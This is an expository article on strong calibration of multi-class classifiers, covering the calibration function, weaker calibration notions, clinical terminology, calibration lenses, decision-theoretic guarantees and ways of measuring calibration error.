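# Strong Calibration: When a Classifier's Whole Probability Vector Matches the Label Distribution

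## What strong calibration requires of a probability vector

A probabilistic classifier gives each input a list of probabilities, one for each possible class. It is strongly calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same list, each class occurs exactly as often as its listed probability. The study of calibration began with weather forecasters who wanted a 70% chance of rain to mean rain on 70% of such days. With two outcomes, a forecast comes down to a single number, so only that number needs checking. With three or more, researchers have often checked only parts of the list, while strong calibration covers all of it at once. Strong calibration is the strictest notion of calibration in common use for classifiers and implies the usual weaker ones. It is also the hardest to verify, because the same list rarely occurs twice.

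The whole probability vector matters when the right action depends on more than the most likely class. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) gives the example of a model that grades tumours from microscope images on a scale of 1 to 4. Overconfidence in high grades can lead to unnecessarily aggressive therapy, and overconfidence in low grades can lead to inadequate therapy. A doctor may have good reason to care about the probability of grade 4 even when grade 1 is the most likely.

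### Conditioning on the prediction

Let X be an input, Y its true label and K the number of classes. The classifier f maps X to a prediction vector f(X), whose K entries are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. The first K−1 entries determine the last, so the simplex has K−1 dimensions. It is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, a single class has probability 1.

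A one-hot label has a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere, so it is a corner of the same simplex that contains the predictions. Averaging the one-hot labels in a group of cases gives the class frequencies in that group. This average is also a point in the simplex, so we can compare it directly with a prediction.

A classifier is strongly calibrated if

P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = p_k

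for every class k and almost every vector p that it outputs. The vertical bar reads "given that", and what stands to its right is the prediction, not the input. The condition takes all the inputs to which the classifier assigned the vector p, however little they otherwise have in common, and concerns the labels of that group as a whole.

Suppose that 100 tissue samples receive the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), which Widmann and colleagues use. If the classifier is strongly calibrated, about 50 of them should turn out to be grade 1, about 10 grade 2, about 10 grade 3 and about 30 grade 4. The counts vary by chance from one batch of 100 to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 for grade 1 and 4.6 for grade 4, so a batch with 46 grade 1 and 33 grade 4 tumours would be no evidence against the classifier. A long run of batches that split 50, 30, 10, 10 would be evidence against it, because grade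 4 would be only a third as common as predicted. Confidence calibration would still hold, because it concerns only the highest probability, and the 0.5 for grade 1 would be correct.

### The calibration function

It helps to have a name for what actually happens at each prediction. The calibration function r sends a prediction vector p to the true label distribution among the inputs that receive p:

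r(p) = (P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p), ..., P(Y = K | f(X) = p)).

Strong calibration then means r(p) = p, and the residual r(p) − p gives the direction and size of any departure from calibration at p. In the bad run of batches above, r(p) is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and the residual is (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2). The entries of a residual always sum to zero because r(p) and p each sum to 1.

The calibration function is easy to confuse with P(Y | X), the label distribution given the input itself. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with an example of ten cases and three classes. The ten cases are treated as the whole population, so their frequencies are exact probabilities.

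| Cases | Features | Labels in class 1, 2, 3 | Prediction f(X) | Calibration function r(f(X)) | Distribution given the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 1, 3) | 3, 1, 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 2) | 0, 2, 2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | (0.00, 0.50, 0.50) |

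The classifier assigns the same vector to the last six cases, so the calibration function pools them: one is in class 1, three are in class 2 and two are in class 3. The features separate these six cases into two groups with quite different labels, but the calibration function has the same value for both groups because it depends on the input only through the prediction. This classifier fails the condition at both of its vectors. A classifier that output the fifth column in place of the fourth would meet the condition, even though it would still give a one-in-three chance of class 3 to two cases that have no chance of it.

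### Why "almost every" vector

In the ten-case example, each vector occurs several times. But most modern classifiers output probabilities that vary continuously, so the chance that two cases share a score is almost zero, as Silva Filho and colleagues note. A test set of 10,000 examples may contain 10,000 different vectors with one label each. The observed frequencies for each vector are then 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, which cannot equal p unless p also gives one class a probability of 1.

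If every single vector has probability zero, conditioning on f(X) = p involves dividing zero by zero. Probability theory avoids this by defining r through regions of the simplex. For every region A into which predictions fall with positive probability, the average of r(f(X)) over the cases with predictions in A must equal the average one-hot label over the same cases. This determines r except on sets of vectors that the classifier outputs with probability zero, where changing r would have no observable effect. That is why the definition requires r(p) = p only for "almost every" p. Equivalently, a classifier is strongly calibrated if the average prediction equals the class frequencies in every such region, however small or oddly shaped.

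Song, Kull and Flach (2018), in *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression*, state the condition for every vector in the simplex. Taken literally, that includes vectors the classifier never outputs, for which there are no labels to compare. Widmann and colleagues write that the condition must hold "almost always", which is more precise.

### What the condition leaves open

Strong calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A classifier that always puts probability 0.7 on the correct class never picks the wrong class, but it is badly miscalibrated, because among the cases that receive any one of its vectors, the class it rates most likely occurs 100% of the time instead of 70%. Conversely, a model that reports the overall proportion of each tumour grade in the population for every patient is perfectly calibrated but highly inaccurate, as Widmann and colleagues point out.

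That second model is one instance of a general theorem. Take any function h of the input, as crude or as fine as you like, and let the classifier g predict the label distribution given h(X):

g(X) = P(Y | h(X)).

Then g is strongly calibrated. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues prove this as the first proposition of *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019). Bröcker had already proved essentially the same result for weather forecasts in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

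Suppose we group the inputs by their value of h and predict, for each input, the class frequencies in its group. The inputs that receive a given vector p come from one or more groups, each with class frequencies p. Pooling groups with identical frequencies leaves those frequencies unchanged, so the class frequencies among all inputs that receive p are also p, as strong calibration requires.

With symbols the argument also covers continuous h. Write 1{Y = k} for the variable that is 1 when the label is k and 0 otherwise. Then

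A classifier g is strongly calibrated if, given its whole probability vector g(X), each class k occurs with probability g_k(X). Any classifier h can be recalibrated to meet this requirement by replacing its output with the vector whose entries are g_k(X) = P(Y = k | h(X)). Because g(X) is a function of h(X), the tower property gives the second line below, and the definition of g_k gives the third:
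P(Y = k | g(X)) = E[ 1{Y = k} | g(X) ]
= E[ E[ 1{Y = k} | h(X) ] | g(X) ]
= E[ g_k(X) | g(X) ]
= g_k(X).

The first line rewrites a probability as an average. The second uses the tower property of conditional expectation, by which averaging within fine groups and then within coarser ones gives the same result as averaging within the coarser groups directly. The property applies because g(X) is a function of h(X), so grouping by h is at least as fine as grouping by g. The third line follows from the definition of g, and the last holds because g(X) determines g_k(X).

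Conversely, if f is strongly calibrated, then f(X) = P(Y | f(X)), which has the required form with h = f. So the strongly calibrated classifiers are exactly those that give the true label distribution within each group for *some* grouping of the inputs. Strong calibration does not restrict which grouping.

If h is constant, all inputs share one drawer, and g predicts the base rates (the overall class frequencies) for every input. If h keeps all inputs distinct, g is P(Y | X), the best prediction that the features allow. The ten cases above include both of these classifiers and a third in between, and all three are strongly calibrated. They can be compared by the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared distance between the prediction vector and the one-hot label, so lower is better. Base rates of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) score 0.64, the fifth column of the table scores 0.52, and the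 last column scores 0.45. The original miscalibrated classifier scores 0.71, so on these ten cases it does worse than ignoring the features, even though it separates the cases into two useful groups.

Since any h will do, a classification problem typically has infinitely many strongly calibrated classifiers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues take encouragement from this: P(Y | X) is almost impossible to find from a finite sample, but there is hope of finding some calibrated classifier, or one close to it. The encouragement has limits, and one of their own examples shows them. Two equally common classes, labelled −1 and 1, produce a single measurement x, which follows a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centred on −1 or on 1. Consider logistic regression, the family of models

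P(Y = −1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + β1 x))).

Only two models in this family are calibrated: the true model, with β0 = 0 and β1 = −2, and the constant model, with both parameters zero, which outputs one half for every input. When β1 is not zero, different values of x receive different predictions, so conditioning on the prediction is the same as conditioning on x, and only the true model is calibrated. More generally, strong calibration requires less than knowing P(Y | X) only to the extent that the classifier gives the same vector to different inputs. The theorem guarantees that calibrated classifiers exist, but not that a given family of models contains a useful one.

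Combining calibrated classifiers does not always produce a calibrated one. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider one forecaster who is always right, giving only probabilities of 0 and 1, and another who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. If it rains on half of all days, the average of their forecasts is 0.75 on rainy days and 0.25 on dry days. Both forecasters are calibrated, but their average is not, because it always rains after a forecast of 0.75 and never after a forecast of 0.25. Choosing at random each day which forecaster to repeat would keep the result calibrated, but it would not improve on the better of the two.

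### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Forecasters compared predicted and observed frequencies long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low.

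In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated calibration from other qualities of a forecast by splitting the Brier score into three terms. The first measures the uncertainty inherent in the events. The second measures the forecasts' reliability, which is the meteorologists' word for calibration. The third measures their resolution, which reflects how well they distinguish between occasions with different outcomes. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate has perfect reliability but no resolution.

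DeGroot and Fienberg formalized the comparison of calibrated forecasters. They call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if adding suitable randomness to the first one's forecasts could statistically reproduce the second's. The least refined forecaster always gives the same forecast, and the most refined is always right. Most of their paper concerns rain or no rain, but the last part covers events with three or more outcomes, such as temperature ranges, and defines calibration for the whole vector as above. They call this "a demanding requirement" and suggest that one might require it for only some of the vectors. Their forecasters choose from a finite list of permitted vectors, which avoids the problem with continuous predictions.

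Bröcker stated the condition in its present form for any finite set of outcomes (such as "rain/hail/snow/sunshine") and extended Murphy's partition from the Brier score to every strictly proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The idea later spread to machine learning. In 2018, Song and colleagues stated the multi-class condition while developing a definition of calibration for models that predict a continuous quantity. A year later, Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a general framework for evaluating classifiers around the calibration function. They noted that machine-learning researchers were calling a classifier "perfectly calibrated" when only its highest probability matched how often the predicted class was correct. Widmann and colleagues distinguished the full condition by naming it calibration in the strong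 sense, or strong calibration.

Strong calibration has several other names. Silva Filho and colleagues call it multiclass calibration, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists joint, full and canonical calibration as further synonyms. Some authors call it distribution calibration. In older work, "reliable" and "well-calibrated" often mean the same thing, but in recent papers on neural networks "calibrated" on its own may well refer only to the highest probability, so it is safest to check what the definition conditions on.

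### The clinical sense of "strong"

In medical statistics, "strong calibration" usually means a different, stricter property. The two literatures overlap, so readers can mistake a result about one property for a result about the other.

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four levels of calibration for models that predict the risk of a single event. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too close together overall, as judged by a simple logistic fit. Moderate calibration requires that among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equal that risk. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every covariate pattern, meaning every combination of the model's predictor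 values.

What clinicians call *moderate* calibration is therefore the two-class case of what machine-learning researchers call strong calibration. Clinicians' strong calibration requires the model to equal P(Y | X), where X is the set of predictors it uses. By the theorem above, this implies the machine-learning condition, but the converse is false. The fifth column of the ten-case table meets the machine-learning condition but not the clinicians', because it gives the same vector to two groups of cases that differ in both features and labels. Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example using a simulated model with two coefficients too large and two too small. Its predicted risks match the event rates perfectly at every level of risk, but the rates for individual covariate patterns fall above and below the predictions.

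They regard strong calibration in their sense as a utopia. It requires the right type of model, with every non-linear effect and interaction between predictors correctly represented. Even checking for it is nearly impossible. Their simulation has only four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 patterns. With 100 patients, many patterns contain one person, whose observed event rate can only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 more to check it, the patterns' observed event rates still didn't match their predicted risks. They matched with 10 million patients for each step.

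Moderate calibration is easier to achieve than strong calibration and still useful for making decisions. Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model have, on average, at least as much clinical benefit as treating everybody or treating nobody. They measure clinical benefit by counting true positives and subtracting false positives, weighted by the harm of needless treatment. A model that is correct for every covariate pattern can provide more benefit than a moderately calibrated one, as it did in their simulation.

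The clinical usage is still current. In guidance on medical prediction models, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, keep the four levels and treat "using a strongly calibrated model" as equivalent to "using the correct model". Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, call a risk model strongly calibrated if it is calibrated for all individuals or, equivalently, for all possible subgroups. But they use "moderate" for calibration on a few subgroups chosen in advance, which is not what Van Calster and colleagues mean by it.

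Feng and colleagues also describe a test for the clinical property. They fix a tolerance and check whether any patient's predicted risk differs from the true risk by more than that. On one part of the data, they train models to predict the residual from the patient's covariates. They then sort the remaining patients by predicted residual and look for a point where the actual residuals change, which would reveal a subgroup whose risk the original model predicts poorly. In an audit of a mortality risk model, this method had more than twice the power of existing tests. A test for this property needs the covariates because the errors it looks for can cancel out among patients who share a predicted risk. Strong calibration in the machine-learning sense allows errors that cancel in this way, so a test for it needs only pairs of prediction vectors and labels.

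## What is lost when only part of the vector is calibrated

Strong calibration is hard to check, so most evaluations check something weaker. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that, with more than two classes, it is common to check only the highest predicted probability. Errors in the other probabilities can then go unnoticed, and whether they matter depends on how people use those probabilities.

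Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine an image classifier in a self-driving car with three classes: no creature, person and animal. For the same image, one classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another outputs (0.9, 0, 0.1). A calibration check that uses only the highest probability treats these outputs as identical. But a car should probably not respond to a 10% chance of a person as it would to a 10% chance of an animal, because people and animals behave differently near a road.

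### Three weaker requirements

Write c(X) for the predicted class, which is the one with the highest probability in f(X), and h(X) for that probability, which is usually called the confidence. Confidence calibration requires

P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X).

Among all the cases with confidence 0.6, whatever the predicted class, the prediction should be right 60% of the time. Top-label calibration makes the same demand separately for each predicted class:

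P(Y = c(X) | c(X), h(X)) = h(X).

Class-wise calibration concerns every entry of the vector, but only one at a time:

P(Y = k | f_k(X)) = f_k(X) for every class k.

Among all the cases in which the classifier gives class 3 a probability of 0.2, whatever the vector's other entries are, class 3 should occur 20% of the time.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, proposed the top-label version because they thought confidence calibration was not the guarantee people want. If a confidence-calibrated model tells a patient that they most likely have disease D, with probability 0.6, the patient can conclude only that 60% of the people given a 0.6 prediction, whatever the disease, had the disease named to them. The patient wants to know how often people who were told "D, 0.6" have D.

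The names are confusing. Before Gupta and Ramdas, some authors used "top-label" for plain confidence calibration, and Lane still lists the two terms as synonyms. The name of the most popular summary measure, "expected calibration error", is also ambiguous. The measure was originally for two-class problems, and researchers later adapted it to many classes by checking only whether the predicted class was right. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the adapted version a separate name because it scores a different two-class problem from the original.

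Strong calibration implies all three of these requirements. Each requirement pools cases with different prediction vectors, and class frequencies that are right for every vector are still right after pooling. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason, since confidence calibration pools over the predicted classes. No other implication holds in general.

A classifier can have top-label calibration without class-wise calibration. For example, if the miscalibrated tumour model from the previous section gives every patient the same vector, its probability for grade 1 is right but its probabilities for grades 2 and 4 are wrong.

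Confidence calibration allows even more to go wrong. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a classifier outputs only two vectors, equally often:

| Prediction f(X) | Predicted class | Actual distribution r(f(X)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | Class 1 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | Class 2 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |

The confidence is 0.6 in both rows. The predicted class is right 70% of the time in one row and 50% in the other, which averages to 60%, so confidence calibration holds. Yet all six predicted probabilities are wrong. For example, class 3 has a predicted probability of zero in the lower row but occurs in a fifth of those cases.

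It is tempting to think of class-wise calibration as confidence calibration plus something extra, and Lane calls it the more restrictive of the two. But a classifier can be class-wise calibrated without being confidence-calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 40 cases in four equal groups:

| Cases | Prediction f(X) | Labels in class 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
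| 10 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has probability 0.4 in 20 cases and is the true class in 8 of them, as class-wise calibration requires, and the other probabilities also match how often their classes occur. But in half of those 20 cases class 2 has probability 0.6, so the confidence is 0.6. The 20 cases with confidence 0.4 are in the top two rows, and the predicted class is right in 4 + 3 = 7 of them, which is 35% rather than the 40% that confidence calibration requires.

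Silva Filho and colleagues describe such cases as rare. One reason is that a probability above 0.5 is always the highest in its vector. "Class k has probability 0.6" and "the predicted class is k, with confidence 0.6" therefore describe the same predictions, so class-wise calibration guarantees top-label calibration wherever the confidence exceeds 0.5. The guarantee doesn't cover less confident predictions, which are most common when there are many classes or the problem is hard.

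### Two classes

With two classes, class-wise and strong calibration are equivalent because one probability determines the other, as *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) points out. Top-label calibration is also equivalent in this case, since the predicted class and its probability determine the whole vector.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues include confidence calibration in this equivalence, and Silva Filho and colleagues repeat the claim. It is false. The vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have the same confidence, so confidence calibration pools them, and errors in one can cancel errors in the other. Gupta and Ramdas have an example in which this happens. They wrote it with many diseases in mind, but it needs only two classes, so it can be retold as a rain forecast:

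| Share of days | Forecast (rain, dry) | Predicted class | Actual frequencies (rain, dry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | (0.6, 0.4) | Rain | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Half | (0.4, 0.6) | Dry | (0.0, 1.0) |

The confidence is 0.6 every day, and the predicted class is right on 20% of the days in one half and 100% in the other, which averages to 60%. The forecaster is therefore confidence-calibrated, even though it overstates the chance of rain by 40 percentage points every day. Silva Filho and colleagues observe later in their survey that the error computed from confidences differs from the ordinary two-class error, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of equivalence.

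Milder versions of this cancellation occur in practice. Gupta and Ramdas examined ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 almost exactly matched the accuracy. But in that range the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8. Few images fell in that range, because nearly 92% of the predictions had confidence of at least 0.9. Among those high-confidence predictions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 when the network predicted class 4.

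Across four network designs, the estimated average top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error. Part of this may be noise, since splitting the images by predicted class leaves fewer in each group and makes chance gaps larger. The difference between class 1 and class 8 looks too large to be noise alone, though that depends on how many images each class had.

### Six predictions that satisfy every partial requirement

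A classifier can satisfy all three partial requirements at once and still get every vector wrong. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct one with three classes and six equally likely predictions:

| Row | Prediction f(X) | Actual distribution r(f(X)) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |
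| 3 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| 6 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |

The classifier is class-wise calibrated because, for each class, the actual frequencies average to the predicted probability over the rows that share that prediction. Class 1 is predicted at 0.1 in rows 1 and 2 (actual frequencies 0.2 and 0.0), 0.3 in rows 3 and 4 (0.2 and 0.4), and 0.6 in rows 5 and 6 (0.7 and 0.5). Class 2 is predicted at 0.1 in rows 3 and 5 (0.2 and 0.0), 0.3 in rows 1 and 6 (0.2 and 0.4), and 0.6 in rows 2 and 4 (0.7 and 0.5). For class 3, the prediction equals the actual frequency in every row.

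The confidence is always 0.6. Down the rows, the predicted class is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. These frequencies average 0.6, so confidence calibration holds. Top-label calibration also holds, because 0.6 is more than one half. But each of the six vectors is wrong by 0.1 in two of its three entries.

Each partial requirement misses these errors because it pools rows whose residuals cancel. Rows 1 and 2 have the same probability for class 1, so class-wise calibration averages an error of 0.1 with an error of −0.1, even though the full vectors differ. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls confidence and class-wise calibration arguably the most widely used notions and describes each as necessary but not sufficient for strong calibration. The six rows show that the two together are not sufficient either.

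### Calibration lenses

Data are rarely plentiful enough to estimate the whole calibration function, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest using "calibration lenses" to inspect chosen aspects of it. A lens is a function ψ(y, p) that turns a label y and a prediction vector p into a simpler outcome. The distribution this outcome would have if labels really followed p becomes the prediction for a new, smaller problem. We can then check whether the new predictions are calibrated.

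One kind of lens groups the classes. If the groups are "cat or dog" and "anything else", the prediction for "cat or dog" is the sum of the cat and dog probabilities, and the outcome is whether the label was either one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups so that they could plot the predictions on a triangle. For LeNet, an early and fairly small network, the gaps between predictions and observed frequencies were small, especially in the parts of the triangle with many predictions. This is consistent with strong calibration, but it applies only to those three groups.

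Another kind of lens keeps the k largest probabilities and discards which classes they belong to. The outcome is the true class's rank by predicted probability if that rank is at most k, and all lower-ranked classes share one remaining outcome. When k = 1, calibration under this lens is confidence calibration.

A strongly calibrated classifier is calibrated through every lens. The simpler prediction depends only on p, so cases that share a simpler prediction can be grouped by their full vectors. Within each group the simpler outcome follows the predicted distribution, so it also does across all of these cases together. A failure through any one lens, if it is too large to be chance, therefore rules out strong calibration.

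A pass is much weaker evidence. For the six-row classifier, the lens with k = 2 always gives the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The runner-up is the true class with frequency 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 in the six rows, an average of 0.3, and the third-ranked class averages 0.1, so the classifier passes. It also passes every lens that merges two of the three classes, because such a lens only separates one class from the rest, which class-wise calibration already covers. Of the lenses that group classes or keep the largest probabilities, only the one that leaves the label unchanged reveals the errors, and passing that lens is equivalent to strong calibration.

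### What the whole vector is worth

The practical case for strong calibration is that it lets people act on the predictions as if they were the truth, whatever their stakes. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the label is y. Someone who believes the prediction p expects action a to cost

Σ_k p_k ℓ(a, k)

and takes the action a*(p) that makes this sum smallest. Now let δ be any rule for choosing an action from the prediction. Among the cases with prediction p, the expected loss from following δ is

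E[ℓ(δ(p), Y) | f(X) = p] = Σ_k r_k(p) ℓ(δ(p), k) = Σ_k p_k ℓ(δ(p), k).

The left-hand equality holds by the definition of r, because p fixes the action and only the label still varies. The right-hand equality is strong calibration. So the loss that the person computes from p is the loss they will suffer on average. And since a*(p) minimises the computed loss, it also minimises the actual one. Averaging over all predictions gives

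E[ℓ(a*(f(X)), Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(δ(f(X)), Y)]

for every rule δ and every loss ℓ. No rule based on the prediction can beat taking the prediction at face value.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives this guarantee for many classes. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, state the two-class version and call its two parts "no surprises" and "no regrets". They credit Foster and Vohra with the converse, that a predictor is calibrated if no remapping of its predictions lowers the expected value of any proper loss. With K classes, the Brier score alone is enough to prove this. Among cases with prediction p, reporting r(p) instead of p lowers the expected Brier score by the squared distance between the two vectors, so this remapping lowers the overall expected score unless r(p) = p almost everywhere.

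The classifier's developer does not need to know the loss in advance. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this for two classes. If the loss from a false positive is four times the loss from a false negative, the best rule is to predict the positive class only when its probability is above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the losses change, the user only has to move the threshold. With an uncalibrated classifier, they would have to search for a good threshold again each time.

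The guarantee holds on average over the cases that receive the same vector, not for each case. It also compares a*(p) only with rules that use the prediction alone. In the ten-case example of the previous section, a strongly calibrated classifier gives class 3 a probability of one third in six cases. A bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the label is class 3 therefore loses money on average over those six cases. But someone who could also see the features would take the bet in four of them, where class 3 occurs half the time, and gain an average of 0.1 per bet.

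For the six-row classifier, both parts of the guarantee fail. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the label is class 1, loses 1 if it is class 2, and costs 0.1 to enter. When the classifier predicts (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the bet appears to have an expected value of 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. The actual label distribution for that prediction is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the true expected value is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1.

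The other rows do not make up for the damage. A person who trusts the predictions takes the bet in rows 3, 5 and 6 and expects to gain 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, a total of 0.7 for one pass through the six rows. The actual gains are −0.1, 0.6 and 0, a total of 0.5. Declining the bet in row 3 would have raised the total to 0.6, and this requires only the prediction vector and the knowledge that it is misleading in that row.

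A bet on class 1 alone would have caused no such surprise on average, because its value depends only on the probability of class 1, and class-wise calibration makes that probability right. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* generalises this by matching each notion of calibration to the losses it covers. Strong calibration covers every loss, class-wise calibration covers decisions about whether the label is one particular class, and confidence calibration covers the decision whether to answer with the predicted class or abstain.

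Some researchers want only confidence calibration, because abstaining is such a common decision. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) argues that a single confidence value is enough for rejecting uncertain predictions, spotting inputs unlike the training data and choosing which examples to label next. It calls stronger notions "both difficult and useless" for these purposes. The argument has merit. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the case to a human has a loss of 0.3, the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.7. When confidence is calibrated, no other confidence threshold gives a lower expected loss.

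But the argument assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad, which is not true when classifying tumour grades or pedestrians. Even when they are equally bad, the guarantee covers only the choice of threshold. The rain forecaster above is confidence-calibrated and always has confidence 0.6, so with these losses the system would abstain every day, for an average loss of 0.3. Answering "dry" every day would be wrong on only 10% of days, for an average loss of 0.1.

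### Cat or dog

People often want the probability of a group of classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, give the example of a user who wants to know whether an image shows an animal, when the classifier has many labels and only cat and dog are animals. They point out that adding the cat and dog probabilities, the natural way to answer, can give a number that is far from calibrated even when the classifier is class-wise calibrated.

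It takes at least four classes for this to happen. With three, any group of two is everything except the third class, so if the third class has the right probability, the group does too. Here is a case with four classes (cat, dog and two others) and four equally likely predictions:

| Prediction (cat, dog, other 1, other 2) | Actual distribution | "Cat or dog", predicted | "Cat or dog", actual |
|---|---|---|---|
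| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each class is calibrated on its own because its errors cancel across rows. When the predicted probability of cat is 0.1, its actual frequency is 0.2 in one row and 0.0 in the other, which average to 0.1. When the prediction is 0.3, the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4, which average to 0.3. The same happens for dog and the other two classes. But the errors add up when the cat and dog probabilities are summed to get the probability of an animal. In the top row, both are 0.1 too low, so the predicted probability of an animal is 0.2 while the actual frequency is 0.4. In the middle rows, both are 0.1 too high, and a prediction of 0.4 corresponds to a frequency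 of 0.2.

The sums also put the rows in the wrong order. A user who sorted the images by their predicted chance of showing an animal would put the middle two rows ahead of the top one, although animals are twice as common in the top row. Averaging over all four rows hides these errors, because the predicted and actual chances of an animal both average 0.4.

A user who knows in advance which group of classes matters can check its calibration with a lens that merges the classes to match. But a classifier may have many users who care about different groups. Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and class-wise calibration covers only the ten splits that separate a single class from the rest. Strong calibration covers all 511, as well as every bet that weighs the classes differently. Researchers have proposed weaker requirements in its place, some of which address only the groups.

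## Measuring the gap between a prediction and its conditional label distribution

Trained classifiers almost never satisfy r(p) = p exactly, so we need to measure how far they are from it. Researchers have not settled on one metric. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics and notes that most work on them concerns two-class problems. For the whole vector, an obvious starting point is to measure the size of the residual r(p) − p at each prediction and average over the classifier's predictions.

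### The average distance

For a distance d between probability vectors, the strong calibration error is

E[d(f(X), r(f(X)))].

Here are four common choices of d, with their values for the six-row classifier of the previous section:

| Distance | d(p, q) | Six-row classifier | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Σ_k \|p_k − q_k\| | 0.2 | 2 |
| Total variation | half of L1 | 0.1 | 1 |
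| L2 (Euclidean) | √(Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²) | about 0.141 | about 1.41 |
| Squared | Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² | 0.02 | 2 |

Every residual of that classifier has one entry of 0.1, one of −0.1 and one of zero, so in each row the L1 distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

All four errors are zero exactly when the classifier is strongly calibrated. Widmann and colleagues note that this holds for any d that is zero only between identical vectors. They also warn that calibration errors have no meaningful unit or scale in general. As the table shows, a reader who doesn't know the distance can learn little from a "calibration error of 0.1". Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the amount of probability the classifier puts on the wrong classes, and also the largest error in the probability of any group of classes.

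The choice of distance also affects how classifiers compare. Suppose one classifier has a residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0) at every prediction, while another has (0.5, −0.5, 0) at a fifth of its predictions and no error elsewhere. The average total variation is 0.1 for both. The average squared distance is 0.02 for the classifier with small, constant errors and 0.1 for the one with rare, large errors.

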